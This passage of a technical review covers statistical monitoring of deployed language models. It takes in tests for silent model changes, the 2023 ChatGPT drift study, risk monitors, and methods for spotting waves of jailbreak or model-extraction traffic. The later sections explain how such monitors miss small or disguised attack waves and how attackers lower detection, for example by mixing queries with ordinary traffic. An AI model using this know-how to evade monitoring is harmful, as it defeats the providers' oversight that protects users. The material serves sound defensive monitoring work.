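| 1 | 62,000 | 79,000 |
| 0.1 | 620 | 3.9 million |
| 0.01 | 11 | no realistic number |

Lowering the temperature therefore helps only if the tester has a border input. At temperature 0, the reply to an ordinary prompt changes only if a different token becomes the most likely. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about compressed models: as the temperature approaches 0, the total variation distance between two models' next-token distributions becomes 1 if their top tokens differ and 0 if they don't.

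Limited precision can make two logits exactly equal, which in theory should almost never happen, and noise from batching can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks from one request to the next. So the noise that makes a simple equality check fail also makes border inputs easy to find. If a provider removed that noise, many border inputs would probably disappear at temperature 0, but the equality check would start to work.

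### How B3IT tests for a change

B3IT first sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer, called border inputs. In lab tests on nine models, between 0.5% and 6% of prompts qualified. B3IT then collects 50 reference replies to each of five border inputs, and each later check collects three new replies per input.

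In its simplest form, the test reports a change if any token appears in one sample but not in the other. This works well with enough replies, but three per prompt are too few. If a prompt has two equally likely answers, three new replies will all be the same a quarter of the time. With five such prompts, the test would raise a false alarm in 76% of checks. Ten new replies per prompt would cut this to about 1%.

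In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead calculated the total variation distance between the old and new replies to each prompt and averaged it over the prompts. For an exact tie, three new replies give a distance of 0.25 on average if nothing has changed, and 0.5 if the model now always gives one of the two answers. All five distances would reach 0.5 by chance in only about one check in 1,000. Even so, an hourly monitor that used this threshold would raise eight or nine false alarms a year. (With so few possible answers, one can estimate the density ratio simply by counting, so RuLSIF would add little here.)

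On an extended version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method, a version of Model Equality Testing at temperature 0, reached 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67 a year. Log probability tracking was slightly more accurate than B3IT. The $2.20 appears to cover 15 requests an hour, so the fair comparison is with the $1.40 for ten hourly log-probability requests, not the $0.14 for one.

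B3IT had an AUC of 0.87 for a single step of fine-tuning, which is impressive for such a small change. If the scores for changed and unchanged models followed bell curves of equal width, one check would detect the change about 48% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate and 23% of the time at a 1% rate. A monitor that runs for months needs a much lower false-alarm rate than either, so it would have to combine evidence from several checks.

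### Tracking 53 endpoints with B3IT

Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 93 endpoints and monitored the 53 that had at least one. They checked each endpoint once a day for 23 days. Finding the border inputs and collecting the reference replies cost less than half a cent per endpoint, and hourly checks would have cost an average of $0.52 a year.

A change counted only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long. This rule removes most brief false alarms but means waiting four days to confirm a change. Eight endpoints met the condition.

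Together AI's public changelog confirms one of the eight alarms. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer 14-billion-parameter one. Much less sensitive tests could also have detected this complete replacement. Two other alarms, on DeepSeek endpoints at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, may reflect similar replacements, since Together AI had redirected the same DeepSeek model a few days earlier. The evidence that B3IT can detect a single step of fine-tuning comes only from the lab.

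Eight changes in 23 days works out to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the log-probability study. The two studies covered different endpoints and periods and used different alarm rules, so the higher rate doesn't show that providers are changing their models more often.

B3IT doesn't work on every endpoint. In a later search of 131 endpoints, the researchers found border inputs on 73% after 1,000 prompts and on 76% after 2,000. Including endpoints that had to generate reasoning before answering raised this to 78%, but those endpoints charge for the extra tokens. Two Amazon Bedrock endpoints serving OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models didn't show their reasoning, so the researchers couldn't see the first token. The search also excluded endpoints that cost more than $0.50 per million tokens on average, so it provides little evidence about the most expensive models.

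### Choosing a probe

These results suggest that a well-chosen prompt can matter more than a sophisticated statistic. B3IT only counts tokens, yet it does far better than a kernel test on ordinary text at the same cost. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives another example, from an audit for a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model. On a probe with many plausible answers, 42% of the copy's individual replies looked suspicious, compared with 6% on a probe with few plausible answers, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate. According to the paper, the best probe also depends on the model, so uncertainty about the answer isn't a reliable guide on its own.

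Border inputs are specific to one model. A border input for one endpoint had 2.4 times the odds of being a border input on another endpoint serving the same model, but only 1.07 times the odds on an endpoint serving a different one. A B3IT user may therefore need to search for new border inputs after a real change. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by using the same prompts for every endpoint, but their system needs 800 short requests for each check. In their own trials, it detected a new model family, a new version, different serving software and 8-bit quantization of a 14-billion-parameter model at the first check. It took 18 checks to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. They don't report a false-alarm rate.

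As in the earlier audits, an alarm from any of these monitors doesn't identify what changed. When Leshin and colleagues' system flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, Parasail explained that a machine had failed and that it had switched to a different hardware provider. In the log-probability study, one alarm on a Chutes endpoint occurred because the token names changed while the probabilities stayed the same, probably due to a superficial change in how the software splits text into tokens. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* found that overriding the configuration of otherwise unchanged models can also cause alarms.

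B3IT gives little information about the size of a change. At a very low temperature, a shift of 0.02 in one logit gap can make the model give only one answer to a prompt that previously had tied answers, and so can replacing the model entirely. The log-probability statistic is more informative because it keeps growing as the probabilities move further apart.

Checking only the first token also misses some changes. A provider could shorten long replies without changing how they begin. A new filter that blocks only dangerous requests would leave the reply to "x" unchanged, even though it could matter a great deal for safety. Chauvin and colleagues recommend running log probability tracking often and investigating more thoroughly when it raises an alarm. An operator should also run the larger tests on a fixed schedule, because some important changes would never trigger an alarm.

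## Does a detected shift mean that behavior got worse?

Most of the tests described so far check only whether two distributions are equal. Two versions of a model almost never have exactly the same output distribution, so with enough data a good test will detect the difference, even if it is harmless.

A p-value doesn't measure the size of a change. Suppose one model's refusal rate rises from 2% to 6% in samples of 200 replies, and another's rises from 2% to 2.1% in samples of 300,000. A standard test gives p-values of about 0.04 and 0.006. The second result is stronger evidence of a change, but few users would notice a change that small. Detections of such small changes are more common with monitors that can detect a single step of fine-tuning.

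These statistics also don't show whether a change is good or bad. MMD and the relative Pearson divergence increase whether a model becomes more or less accurate.

### The 2023 ChatGPT study

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) shows how hard it can be to tell a change from a decline. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks. The table gives some of the results for GPT-4.

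| Measure | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers correctly identified as prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Programs that passed their tests exactly as the model wrote them | 52% | 10% |
| Programs that passed after removal of any text that wasn't code | 52% | 70% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% |
| Opinion-survey questions answered | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Medical-exam questions answered correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

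The apparent collapse in programming came from formatting. The prompt asked for code only, but the June version added marks that make a chat window display text as code, and these stopped the programs from running. With the marks removed, the June version wrote correct programs for 35 of the 50 problems, compared with 26 for the March version, though with so few problems the improvement could be chance. However, a product that ran the model's code directly would have stopped working most of the time, even if the code had improved.

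The result on prime numbers depended heavily on the test set. The first version of the study tested GPT-4 on 500 primes, and the model's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4% (Scientific American, *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) tried 500 composite numbers instead and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". The model's default guess had changed, but neither version was good at the task.

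Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers, which gave the figures in the table. The fall from 84.0% to 51.1% does not establish a loss of ability, because a simple shortcut can reach the higher score. About two-thirds of the composite numbers between 1,000 and 20,000 are divisible by 2 or 5, which the last digit reveals. Calling those numbers composite and all the rest prime would score about 84%. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded numbers with small factors, which removes this shortcut.

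Even so, the model's behavior had changed a great deal. The prompt included an instruction to think step by step, which raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow the instruction, and the average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4.

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capabilities (what it can do with a suitable prompt) from its behavior on a particular prompt. They conclude that the study found changes in behavior but no evidence of lost capability. They add that a prompt that stops working can harm users as much as a lost capability.

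Whether the other changes are improvements depends on what the model is for. Answering fewer sensitive questions probably made GPT-4 safer, and the success rate of a well-known jailbreak fell from 78% to 31%. Refusing to answer opinion surveys is a fault for a researcher studying the model's opinions, but others may prefer it.

An average can also change little when many individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel out. On the medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell by only 4.2 percentage points, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the update corrected some errors and introduced others. Chen and colleagues ran the same version twice on the opinion survey to estimate how many answers would change by chance. GPT-3.5's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, whereas 27% differed between the two versions.

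### Ignoring changes below a tolerance

One way to avoid alarms about trivial changes is to test whether a change is larger than some tolerance ε. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, do this for one behavior at a time, such as toxicity. Their test works as follows:

1. Send the same prompt to the original model and the current one.
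2. Use an automatic scorer to give each reply a behavior score between 0 and 1. Call the original model's score b and the current model's score b'.
3. Apply a small neural network φ to both scores. The network learns from earlier prompts to give higher values to the original model's scores than to the current model's.
4. Multiply a running total, which starts at 1, by (1 + φ(b) − φ(b')) / e^ε.
5. Raise an alarm if the total reaches 20, update φ, and repeat with a new prompt.

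The tolerance applies to the largest average difference, φ(b) − φ(b'), that any network of the chosen type could produce. If that difference is at most ε, the numerator in step 4 averages at most 1 + ε. Since 1 + ε is never more than e^ε, the total does not grow on average. This is a betting test, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the audit runs.

The test may still miss changes only slightly above the tolerance, because the total grows in the long run only if log(1 + φ(b) − φ(b')) averages more than ε. When the scores vary, this average is always lower than the average of φ(b) − φ(b').

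Richter and colleagues first set the tolerance to zero and looked for changes in toxicity. They removed the safety training from Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B by fine-tuning, and saved ten altered versions of each. For Llama, the test detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of trials, each using up to 2,000 prompts, and larger changes took fewer prompts to detect. When the test compared each original model with itself, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

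They then fine-tuned Llama on five groups of ordinary tasks to see whether this affected its toxicity. They set the tolerance at 0.0038, the distance produced by changing only Llama's sampling settings. With up to 4,000 prompts per trial, the test flagged all five versions every time. Surprisingly, the most toxic model was fine-tuned on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes. It was more toxic than a version of Llama that other developers had trained to refuse less.

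Basing the tolerance on a difference people already accept is sensible, because a distance of 0.0038 means little on its own. For translation, Richter and colleagues used the distance between Llama's scores with and without examples in the prompt. They then replaced Llama with Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, and the test detected the change in nearly every trial after only 100 prompts.

In this case, though, the translations had improved. The average BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 0.17 to 0.30. So a tolerance can prevent alarms about small changes, but an auditor still has to check the scores to see whether a large change is harmful.

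The auditor also needs a good scorer. Richter and colleagues note that nobody yet has a reliable one for some of the most important behaviors, such as deception.

### Testing whether errors have increased

An operator who cares only about harm can use a one-sided test. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, monitor a model's risk, which is the average of some loss. The loss could be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, in which case the risk is the error rate. Their method raises an alarm when

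lower bound on current risk > upper bound on reference risk + tolerance.

With high probability, the lower bound holds at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check it after every answer. Because an improvement lowers the risk, it shouldn't trigger an alarm.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tested the method on an image classifier trained on clean handwritten digits. They blurred some images, drew zigzags over others, and moved the digits in a third set. With a tolerance of 10 percentage points, only moving the digits consistently triggered the alarm, although a person would arguably find this the mildest change. A two-sample test on the pixels could have detected all three changes without showing which one mattered.

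The method makes no assumption about how the data change, but it requires independent observations, a loss with a known upper limit, and the correct answers for at least some of the new data. When the data keep changing, it tests the average risk since monitoring began, which can delay detection. Suppose a model makes errors on 10% of its first 10,000 answers and 30% afterwards. With a tolerance of five points, the overall error rate doesn't cross the 15% limit until about 3,300 answers after the change, even without statistical uncertainty. Starting a new test at every step, as Shin and colleagues do, avoids this delay but weakens the false-alarm guarantee.

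Getting correct labels often takes a lot of work, since a person may have to check each reply. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by combining a few human labels with many automatic ones. Suppose a judge model marks 12% of 1,500 replies as wrong. On another 100 replies, the judge marks 10% as wrong and people mark 15%. The judge seems to underestimate the error rate by five percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 17%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor, but it will be noisier.

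Automatic labels helped modestly in their language-model experiment. They monitored a small Qwen model as its questions became harder, with one labeled and 15 unlabeled questions at each step. The average error rate passed the limit at step 280. A monitor that used only the true labels raised an alarm at about step 530, and one that added automatic labels did so at about step 500. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the alarm came at about step 450. The default settings allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, so a stricter monitor would take longer.

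### Detecting harm without correct answers

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, need correct answers only before deployment. They train a second model to predict the size of the main model's error from the input. They then choose a threshold for flagging inputs and monitor how many the second model flags.

Suppose that 15% of answers in the reference period have large errors. The second model flags 12% of inputs, of which 10 points are correct flags and 2 points are false ones. Later it flags 20%. If false flags still make up no more than 2 points, at least 18% of answers now have large errors, so the rate has risen. (A real test also allows for sampling error.)

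The guarantee therefore depends on the assumption that false flags don't become more common. That assumption could easily fail if, for example, new users write in an unfamiliar style that the second model wrongly associates with errors. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments, but an operator can't check the assumption on new data without some correct answers. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of methods that use no labels.

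A more basic limitation is that the second model receives only the inputs. If a provider replaces the main model with a worse one and users send the same prompts, the number of flags won't change. The method can detect a harmful input shift but not a behavior shift. Also giving the second model the replies might help, but it would then need to detect errors made by a model whose replies it wasn't trained on.

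The results also come from much simpler models than chatbots. One task was to predict from US census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. On data from different states and years, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 1%. It is impressive that the method worked this well, because the second model predicted individual errors poorly in most of the experiments.

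### Small effects on current models

Users often complain that a model has become worse since its release. LiveNerf, an open-source project, tested this for Claude Opus 5.5 in autumn 2026. The project first asked the model 2,336 questions four times each (NinjaHawk, 2026, *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*). The model got about 97% of them either always right or always wrong, so LiveNerf kept 78 that it got right only some of the time and asked them every day.

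Accuracy was 58.4% in the first ten days, 59.2% in the next ten and 57.1% in the ten after that. Neither later figure differs significantly from the first. The standard error of each comparison was 1.8 percentage points, so a test at the 5% level would have 80% power only against changes of about 5 points or more. With its stricter 99% threshold, LiveNerf could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points or more.

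The 95% confidence interval for the latest change runs from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 2, so the results don't show that the model stayed the same. To show that a model has not become meaningfully worse, one has to reverse the null hypothesis and test whether the data reject a fall in accuracy of at least the tolerance. At the 5% level, LiveNerf's data rule out a fall of more than about 4.5 points. If the model had not changed, the project would need about five times as much data in each period to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point fall.

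A 5-point fall on these questions might also matter less than it sounds, because it would lower accuracy on the original 2,336 questions by less than 0.2 points if performance on the others stayed the same. Choosing borderline questions makes the test more sensitive but the size of a change harder to interpret. This selection also seems to favor faulty questions. In a review of 80 questions, LiveNerf found eight answer keys that looked wrong and about 30 ambiguous questions.

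LiveNerf also made deliberate changes to see what it could detect. The uncertainties in the table are standard errors.

| Deliberate change | Change in accuracy | Change in output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort | −4.2 ± 3.9 points | −26% |
| Low instead of high reasoning effort | −8.3 ± 4.5 points | −62% |
| Opus 5 instead of Opus 5.5 | −3.8 ± 6.3 points | −23% |

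These changes were much clearer in the number of tokens than in accuracy. But a model that writes fewer tokens may be more efficient, so a fall in length is a reason to test quality but doesn't prove that quality has fallen. In the daily measurements, the median length stayed between 588 and 606 tokens.

*GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) followed 16 models on about 100 short everyday tasks, such as identifying birds and decoding ciphers, though some of the more expensive models ran only weekly or less often. Between August 17 and August 31, 2026, scores rose and fell enough to change the models' ranking, but no model showed a consistent trend. The paper suggests that models may both improve and deteriorate after release.

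Chance could explain much of this variation. If an unchanged model averages 72% on 100 tasks, its scores on repeated runs can have a standard deviation of up to 4.5 points. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 averaged 73% and 72%, so they would often swap places even if neither changed. The two DeepSeek models varied most, but they took only the 35 or so text tasks, which makes their scores noisier. Running the benchmark several times on the same day would show how much variation to expect from an unchanged model.

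In an earlier trial, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell slightly between July 26 and July 27, and OpenAI announced changes to the model on July 29. A slight fall on one day is weak evidence that the benchmark detected those changes, although the timing is suggestive. GardenBench also has the 2023 study's formatting problem, because it marks a correct answer as wrong if the model adds an explanation. The researchers do this deliberately to test whether models follow instructions, so a lower score doesn't necessarily mean that a model has lost knowledge or reasoning ability.

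### When quality falls but replies look the same

A model can also become much less accurate without any obvious change in its replies. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested three older or smaller models in 100-turn conversations that required them to keep track of things like a budget or a warehouse's stock. Accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. This happened even when the questions did not become harder. When the models instead received a correct summary of the current state at each turn, accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

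Measures that don't require the correct answer showed little sign of this collapse. For GPT-4o-mini, the logical coherence score fell only from 0.54 to 0.47, and the similarity between repeated replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model could reason consistently from the wrong stock level. A two-sample test might detect the rise in similarity, but an operator could easily mistake it for an improvement.

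Şenol also tried standard change detectors, including CUSUM, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5%. In conversations with the full history, detectors that didn't monitor accuracy caught at most 11% of the planned increases in difficulty within 33 turns, partly because accuracy began to fall at the first turn and the detectors had no normal period to use as a reference.

Even a monitor with access to every correct answer needs more than one conversation to detect a moderate fall in accuracy. Suppose accuracy starts at 80% and the monitor averages the last 20 answers. For a single check with a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, Şenol's formula gives a smallest detectable fall of 24 points. Pooling six conversations at the same turn reduces this to 10 points, and pooling 18 reduces it to 5. In simulations of the detectors, which check repeatedly, accuracy had to fall by about 50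 points for one conversation to be enough, while pooling 18 could reveal a fall of 10 points.

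## Can shifts in prompts reveal a wave of jailbreak attempts?

Jailbreak attempts, or prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, can arrive in waves because users share successful attacks online and others adopt them (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025, *JailbreaksOverTime*). A wave is an input shift, so an operator may be able to detect it in the prompts before it affects the model's answers.

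### How much a small wave changes the traffic

Let p' be the density of normal prompts, and suppose that a share ε of current prompts comes from a new distribution with density a. The current density is then

p = (1 − ε)p' + εa,

and the density ratio is p/p' = 1 + ε(a/p' − 1). Putting this into the plain Pearson divergence gives

½ ∫ (p/p' − 1)² p' = ½ε² ∫ (a/p' − 1)² p' = ½ε² χ²(a‖p'),

where χ²(a‖p') is the chi-squared divergence of the attack prompts from normal ones. A wave one-tenth the size therefore produces one-hundredth of the signal. The squared MMD shrinks in the same way. Since the noise in these estimates falls like 1/n when nothing has changed, the smaller wave takes about a hundred times as many prompts to detect.

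For example, if every attack prompt is of a kind that makes up 1% of normal traffic, χ²(a‖p') is 1/0.01 − 1 = 99. The divergence is then 0.5 for a 10% wave and 0.005 for a 1% wave.

If the attack prompts are unlike any reference prompt, the plain divergence is infinite, but the relative divergence is not. With ε = 1% and α = 0.1, the relative density ratio is 10 for attack prompts and 0.991 for the rest, so the divergence is

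½(0.99 × 0.991 + 0.01 × 10) − ½ = 0.041.

In the other direction it is 0.005. The table shows how these values change with the size of the wave.

| Attack share of traffic | Plain divergence, attacks resemble 1% of normal prompts | Relative divergence, attacks unlike any normal prompt | Same, other direction | Chance that 50 prompts contain no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.049 | 0.5% |
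| 1% | 0.0050 | 0.041 | 0.0045 | 60.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.00005 | 0.0041 | 0.00045 | 95.1% |

If the attack prompts are completely new, the relative divergence falls only in proportion as the wave shrinks, because the ratio for those prompts stays at its limit of 10. By Yamada and colleagues' variance formula, a 1% wave gives a signal about 1.4 times the noise in both directions when each sample has 200 prompts, so the direction with the larger divergence is not more sensitive.

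The values in the last column limit how well any method can do. If 1% of prompts are attacks, a window of 50 prompts contains none about 60% of the time, so a test with a 5% false-alarm rate can't detect the wave in more than about 43% of windows that size. It takes 300 prompts to have a 95% chance of including at least one attack.

Real waves may be smaller than 1%. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examined 777,453 public conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models. Jailbreaks, hostility and requests for harmful content together made up at most 4.96% of user messages, or 0.90% after a correction for false positives. Ordinary products probably see a smaller share, since *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found that the same data contain more conversations testing a model's limits than other collections do.

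An operator can make a wave easier to detect by splitting the traffic. If attacks are 1% of all prompts but 20% of those from new accounts, the plain divergence is 400 times as large among new accounts as across all traffic. Jailbreak attempts in the Chatbot Arena data were also concentrated in the first message of a conversation, so testing only first messages should help.

### Ranking prompts for review

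After an alarm, someone has to find out which prompts caused it. The density ratio helps here too. If a current prompt has density ratio r, the probability that it came from the wave is

εa/p = 1 − (1 − ε)/r.

If a wave makes up 1% of prompts (ε = 0.01), a prompt with density ratio r = 2 has about a 50% probability of belonging to it, and a prompt with r = 5 has about an 80% probability. A higher ratio always means a higher probability, so the operator can rank the prompts without knowing ε or having labeled examples of attacks. The relative density ratio gives the same ranking.

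Yamada and colleagues rank outliers this way, but they put the sample that contains the outliers in the denominator, so outliers score close to zero. In their two-sample tests, this arrangement and a large α seemed to work well when the denominator sample was known to cover a wider range than the other sample. Prompts collected during a wave of new attacks would likewise cover a wider range than earlier prompts.

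An estimated ratio gives a much worse ranking than the true one. In the outlier experiment described earlier, the AUC was about 0.85 with ten dimensions. Suppose a ranking of 10,000 prompts, including 100 attacks, had the same AUC, and the scores of attacks and other prompts followed bell curves of equal width. Reviewing the top 120 prompts would find about 20 attacks. That is far more than the one or two expected in a random sample of 120, but about 80 attacks would go unread.

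*Trust The Typical* (2026) scores each prompt by comparing it with a reference set of safe prompts, without using a current sample. This can catch a single strange prompt, which a density ratio is unlikely to do. But it may also flag unusual prompts that a few users have always sent, whereas the density ratio is high only for kinds of prompt that have become more common.

### Counting what a classifier flags

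Most operators already have some idea of what an attack looks like, and using that knowledge makes detection much easier. Suppose a jailbreak classifier normally flags 0.2% of prompts but flags 1% during a wave of attempts. In a window of 5,000 prompts, the expected number of flags rises from 10 to 50. An alarm set at 25 flags would go off by chance in about one of every 21,000 normal windows, and would miss a wave of this size less than once in 10,000 windows.

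A 1% wave would produce this rise if the classifier recognized 80% of the attacks. A general test could need far more data to detect the same wave. In the Gaussian example with 768 dimensions, suppose attack prompts lie five standard deviations from the average normal prompt. A 1% wave then moves the overall average by 0.05 standard deviations, and detecting that shift takes about 78,000 prompts per sample, as calculated earlier. But someone who knew the direction of the difference could correctly classify more than 99% of individual prompts.

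The count of flagged prompts fails to reveal a wave when the classifier misses most of the attacks. If it flags only 5% of a new kind of attack, a wave that makes up 1% of prompts raises the expected count from 10 to about 12. General tests are therefore useful mainly for attacks that the classifier misses.

It is hard to say how quickly jailbreak classifiers become outdated. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A classifier trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attacks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Even with a 5.5% miss rate, a classifier would detect nearly all the attempts in a wave. Retraining the classifier every week on its own labels kept the average miss rate at 0.3%, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

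Those results cover reusable, human-written attacks by people who weren't trying to evade the classifier. Piet and colleagues expect self-training to fail against completely new kinds of attack, so they built a second monitor to catch them. It starts from harmful replies and checks whether the same wording gets the model to answer other harmful requests. It missed 4.1% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.2% for the retrained classifier, but it found some new kinds that the classifier missed.

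Density-ratio tests may suit waves in which many people reuse the same text. Piet and colleagues simulated such reuse by drawing 3,000 of their attempts from only 76 texts, which they sampled according to votes on the website that collected them. Copies of one text form a narrow peak in a region where normal prompts may be rare, and density-ratio measures give such peaks more weight than MMD does. But one persistent user can create the same peak, so the operator should also count the accounts.

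### Harmless surges and inconspicuous attacks

The formula ½ε² χ²(a‖p') doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. A new customer who sends 5% of all prompts in a previously rare language produces 25 times the divergence of a 1% attack wave that is equally unlike normal traffic. A major news story can do the same. The customer's prompts would also come top in the ranking and could hide a smaller attack beneath them. (Regular daily and weekly cycles add to the problem.)

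One remedy is to filter the traffic first, for example by testing only prompts that the model refused. This removes many harmless surges and increases the share of attacks in what remains. Tamkin and colleagues did something similar before the 2024 US elections. They had Claude select conversations about US politics, grouped these by topic, and passed the groups to staff for review. Many were harmless, such as explanations of the political system, but some led Anthropic to remove accounts.

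A surge in harmless prompts can also increase the number that a classifier flags. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged résumés, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. More résumés during a busy hiring season could therefore look like a small wave of misuse.

Attacks that resemble ordinary prompts cause the opposite problem. If they all belong to a kind of request that makes up 20% of normal traffic, χ²(a‖p') is only 4, and a 1% wave raises that kind's share from 20% to 20.8%. Even a test that counted exactly that kind of request would need about 16,000 prompts for 80% power at a 5% false-alarm rate.

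### Trials on attack traffic

No published study seems to have tested density-ratio estimation on a wave of jailbreak attempts. *Blink of an eye* (2025) uses a likelihood ratio to detect jailbreaks, but it compares the probabilities that an aligned and an unaligned model assign to a text, not two periods of traffic. When applied to the prompt alone, this method detected at most 8% of attacks in any category at a 1% false-positive rate.

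The closest trial used MMD to detect model extraction, in which someone sends many queries to train a copy of the model on its answers. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) compared embeddings of 1,500 incoming queries with a reference sample of normal ones. They used the same mixture model as above and tested 14 combinations of attack and normal queries.

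| Attack share of the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The test could probably have detected more of the 5% waves. Its threshold came from comparisons between single pairs of normal samples, but each incoming window's score was an average of 20 comparisons, so it varied less. That would explain why the test flagged only 0.3% of normal windows when the intended rate was 5%.

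On five of the combinations, the test detected a 5% attack share 74% of the time with windows of 1,500 queries and 1% of the time with windows of 100. The trial didn't include a 1% share. If the ε² rule holds, detecting one at the 59% rate in the table would take about 25 times as many queries, or 37,500 per window.

The normal queries mostly came from single benchmarks, such as film reviews or news articles. A chatbot's traffic is far more varied, which would probably make the same attack harder to detect. Attackers can also choose less conspicuous queries. In one setting, this cut detection of attacks making up 5% of queries from 84% to between 70% and 78%, but it also lowered the copied model's accuracy from 76% to 67%. It is unknown whether jailbreakers would face a similar trade-off.

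The test is weaker when the reference sample already contains attacks, because the signal then depends on the difference between the old and new attack shares. Liu, Guo and Dong found that the detection rate for a 5% attack share in new data fell from 60% to 31% when attacks made up 1% of the reference data, and to 0.3% when they made up 5%. Slowly growing attacks are therefore another reason to keep the reference sample frozen.

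Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, tested a monitor on jailbreaks themselves. It takes a stream of attack prompts and tests whether they come from any known attack method:

1. For each prompt and each known method, find the share of stored prompts from that method that are at least as unusual for it. This share is a p-value.
2. Average −log p over the last ten prompts, separately for each method.
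3. Take the smallest average, which belongs to the method that best explains the recent prompts.
4. Raise an alarm if this value stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

A switch between two known methods should therefore rarely cause an alarm. In streams that switched to an unknown method halfway through, the monitor detected the switch within 500 prompts 46% of the time. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream did so 65% of the time. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known method. Methods that resembled a known one were much harder to detect.

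These streams contained only attack prompts. In live traffic with 1% attacks, ten consecutive prompts would contain no attacks about 90% of the time. An operator would first have to pick out suspected attacks with a classifier, and any attacks it missed would never reach the monitor. The monitor could still show that the attacks being caught are of a new kind, which is a good reason to look for others that the classifier missed.

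### What providers have found

Providers have found coordinated misuse by looking for groups of similar conversations. Clio, the Anthropic system that Tamkin and colleagues describe, has a language model summarize each conversation, embeds the summaries, and groups them with a standard clustering algorithm. In one large group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but an investigation showed that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic banned them.

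Clio can also show how fast each group is growing. Dividing a group's current share of traffic by its share in an earlier period gives a crude density ratio, so this is close to the ranking method above. Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding rare behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse. They also don't report how often it misses a coordinated campaign.

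Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a much larger case of model extraction. Three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. A typical prompt looked harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. One network mixed these prompts with unrelated customer requests, which lowers ε. When Anthropic released a new model, one company redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, so a monitor that needs weeks of data could miss the change.

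Anthropic traced these campaigns partly through internet addresses, payment methods and the timing of requests. An operator could add such information to the features it tests. An attacker who disguises the text of prompts may still reveal a campaign through the timing of the requests.

Other reports mostly describe targeted monitoring and investigation. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's leads come from detection tools, enforcement staff, outside partners and public sources. Anthropic also studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, then used the results to update its classifiers and internal probes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) present case studies of operations the companies disrupted. These cases show that providers catch some coordinated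 misuse, but they aren't enough to estimate a monitor's power, because they exclude waves that nobody noticed.

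## What do production monitoring systems use?

Companies that monitor deployed models mostly use simpler statistics than the ones researchers have tested on language models. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) reviews 136 publications, 100 from academic venues and 36 from less formal sources such as preprints, company blogs and tool documentation. The table lists some of these statistics and how many of the publications used each one to detect a change in a model's inputs.

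| Statistic | Academic | Less formal |
|---|---|---|
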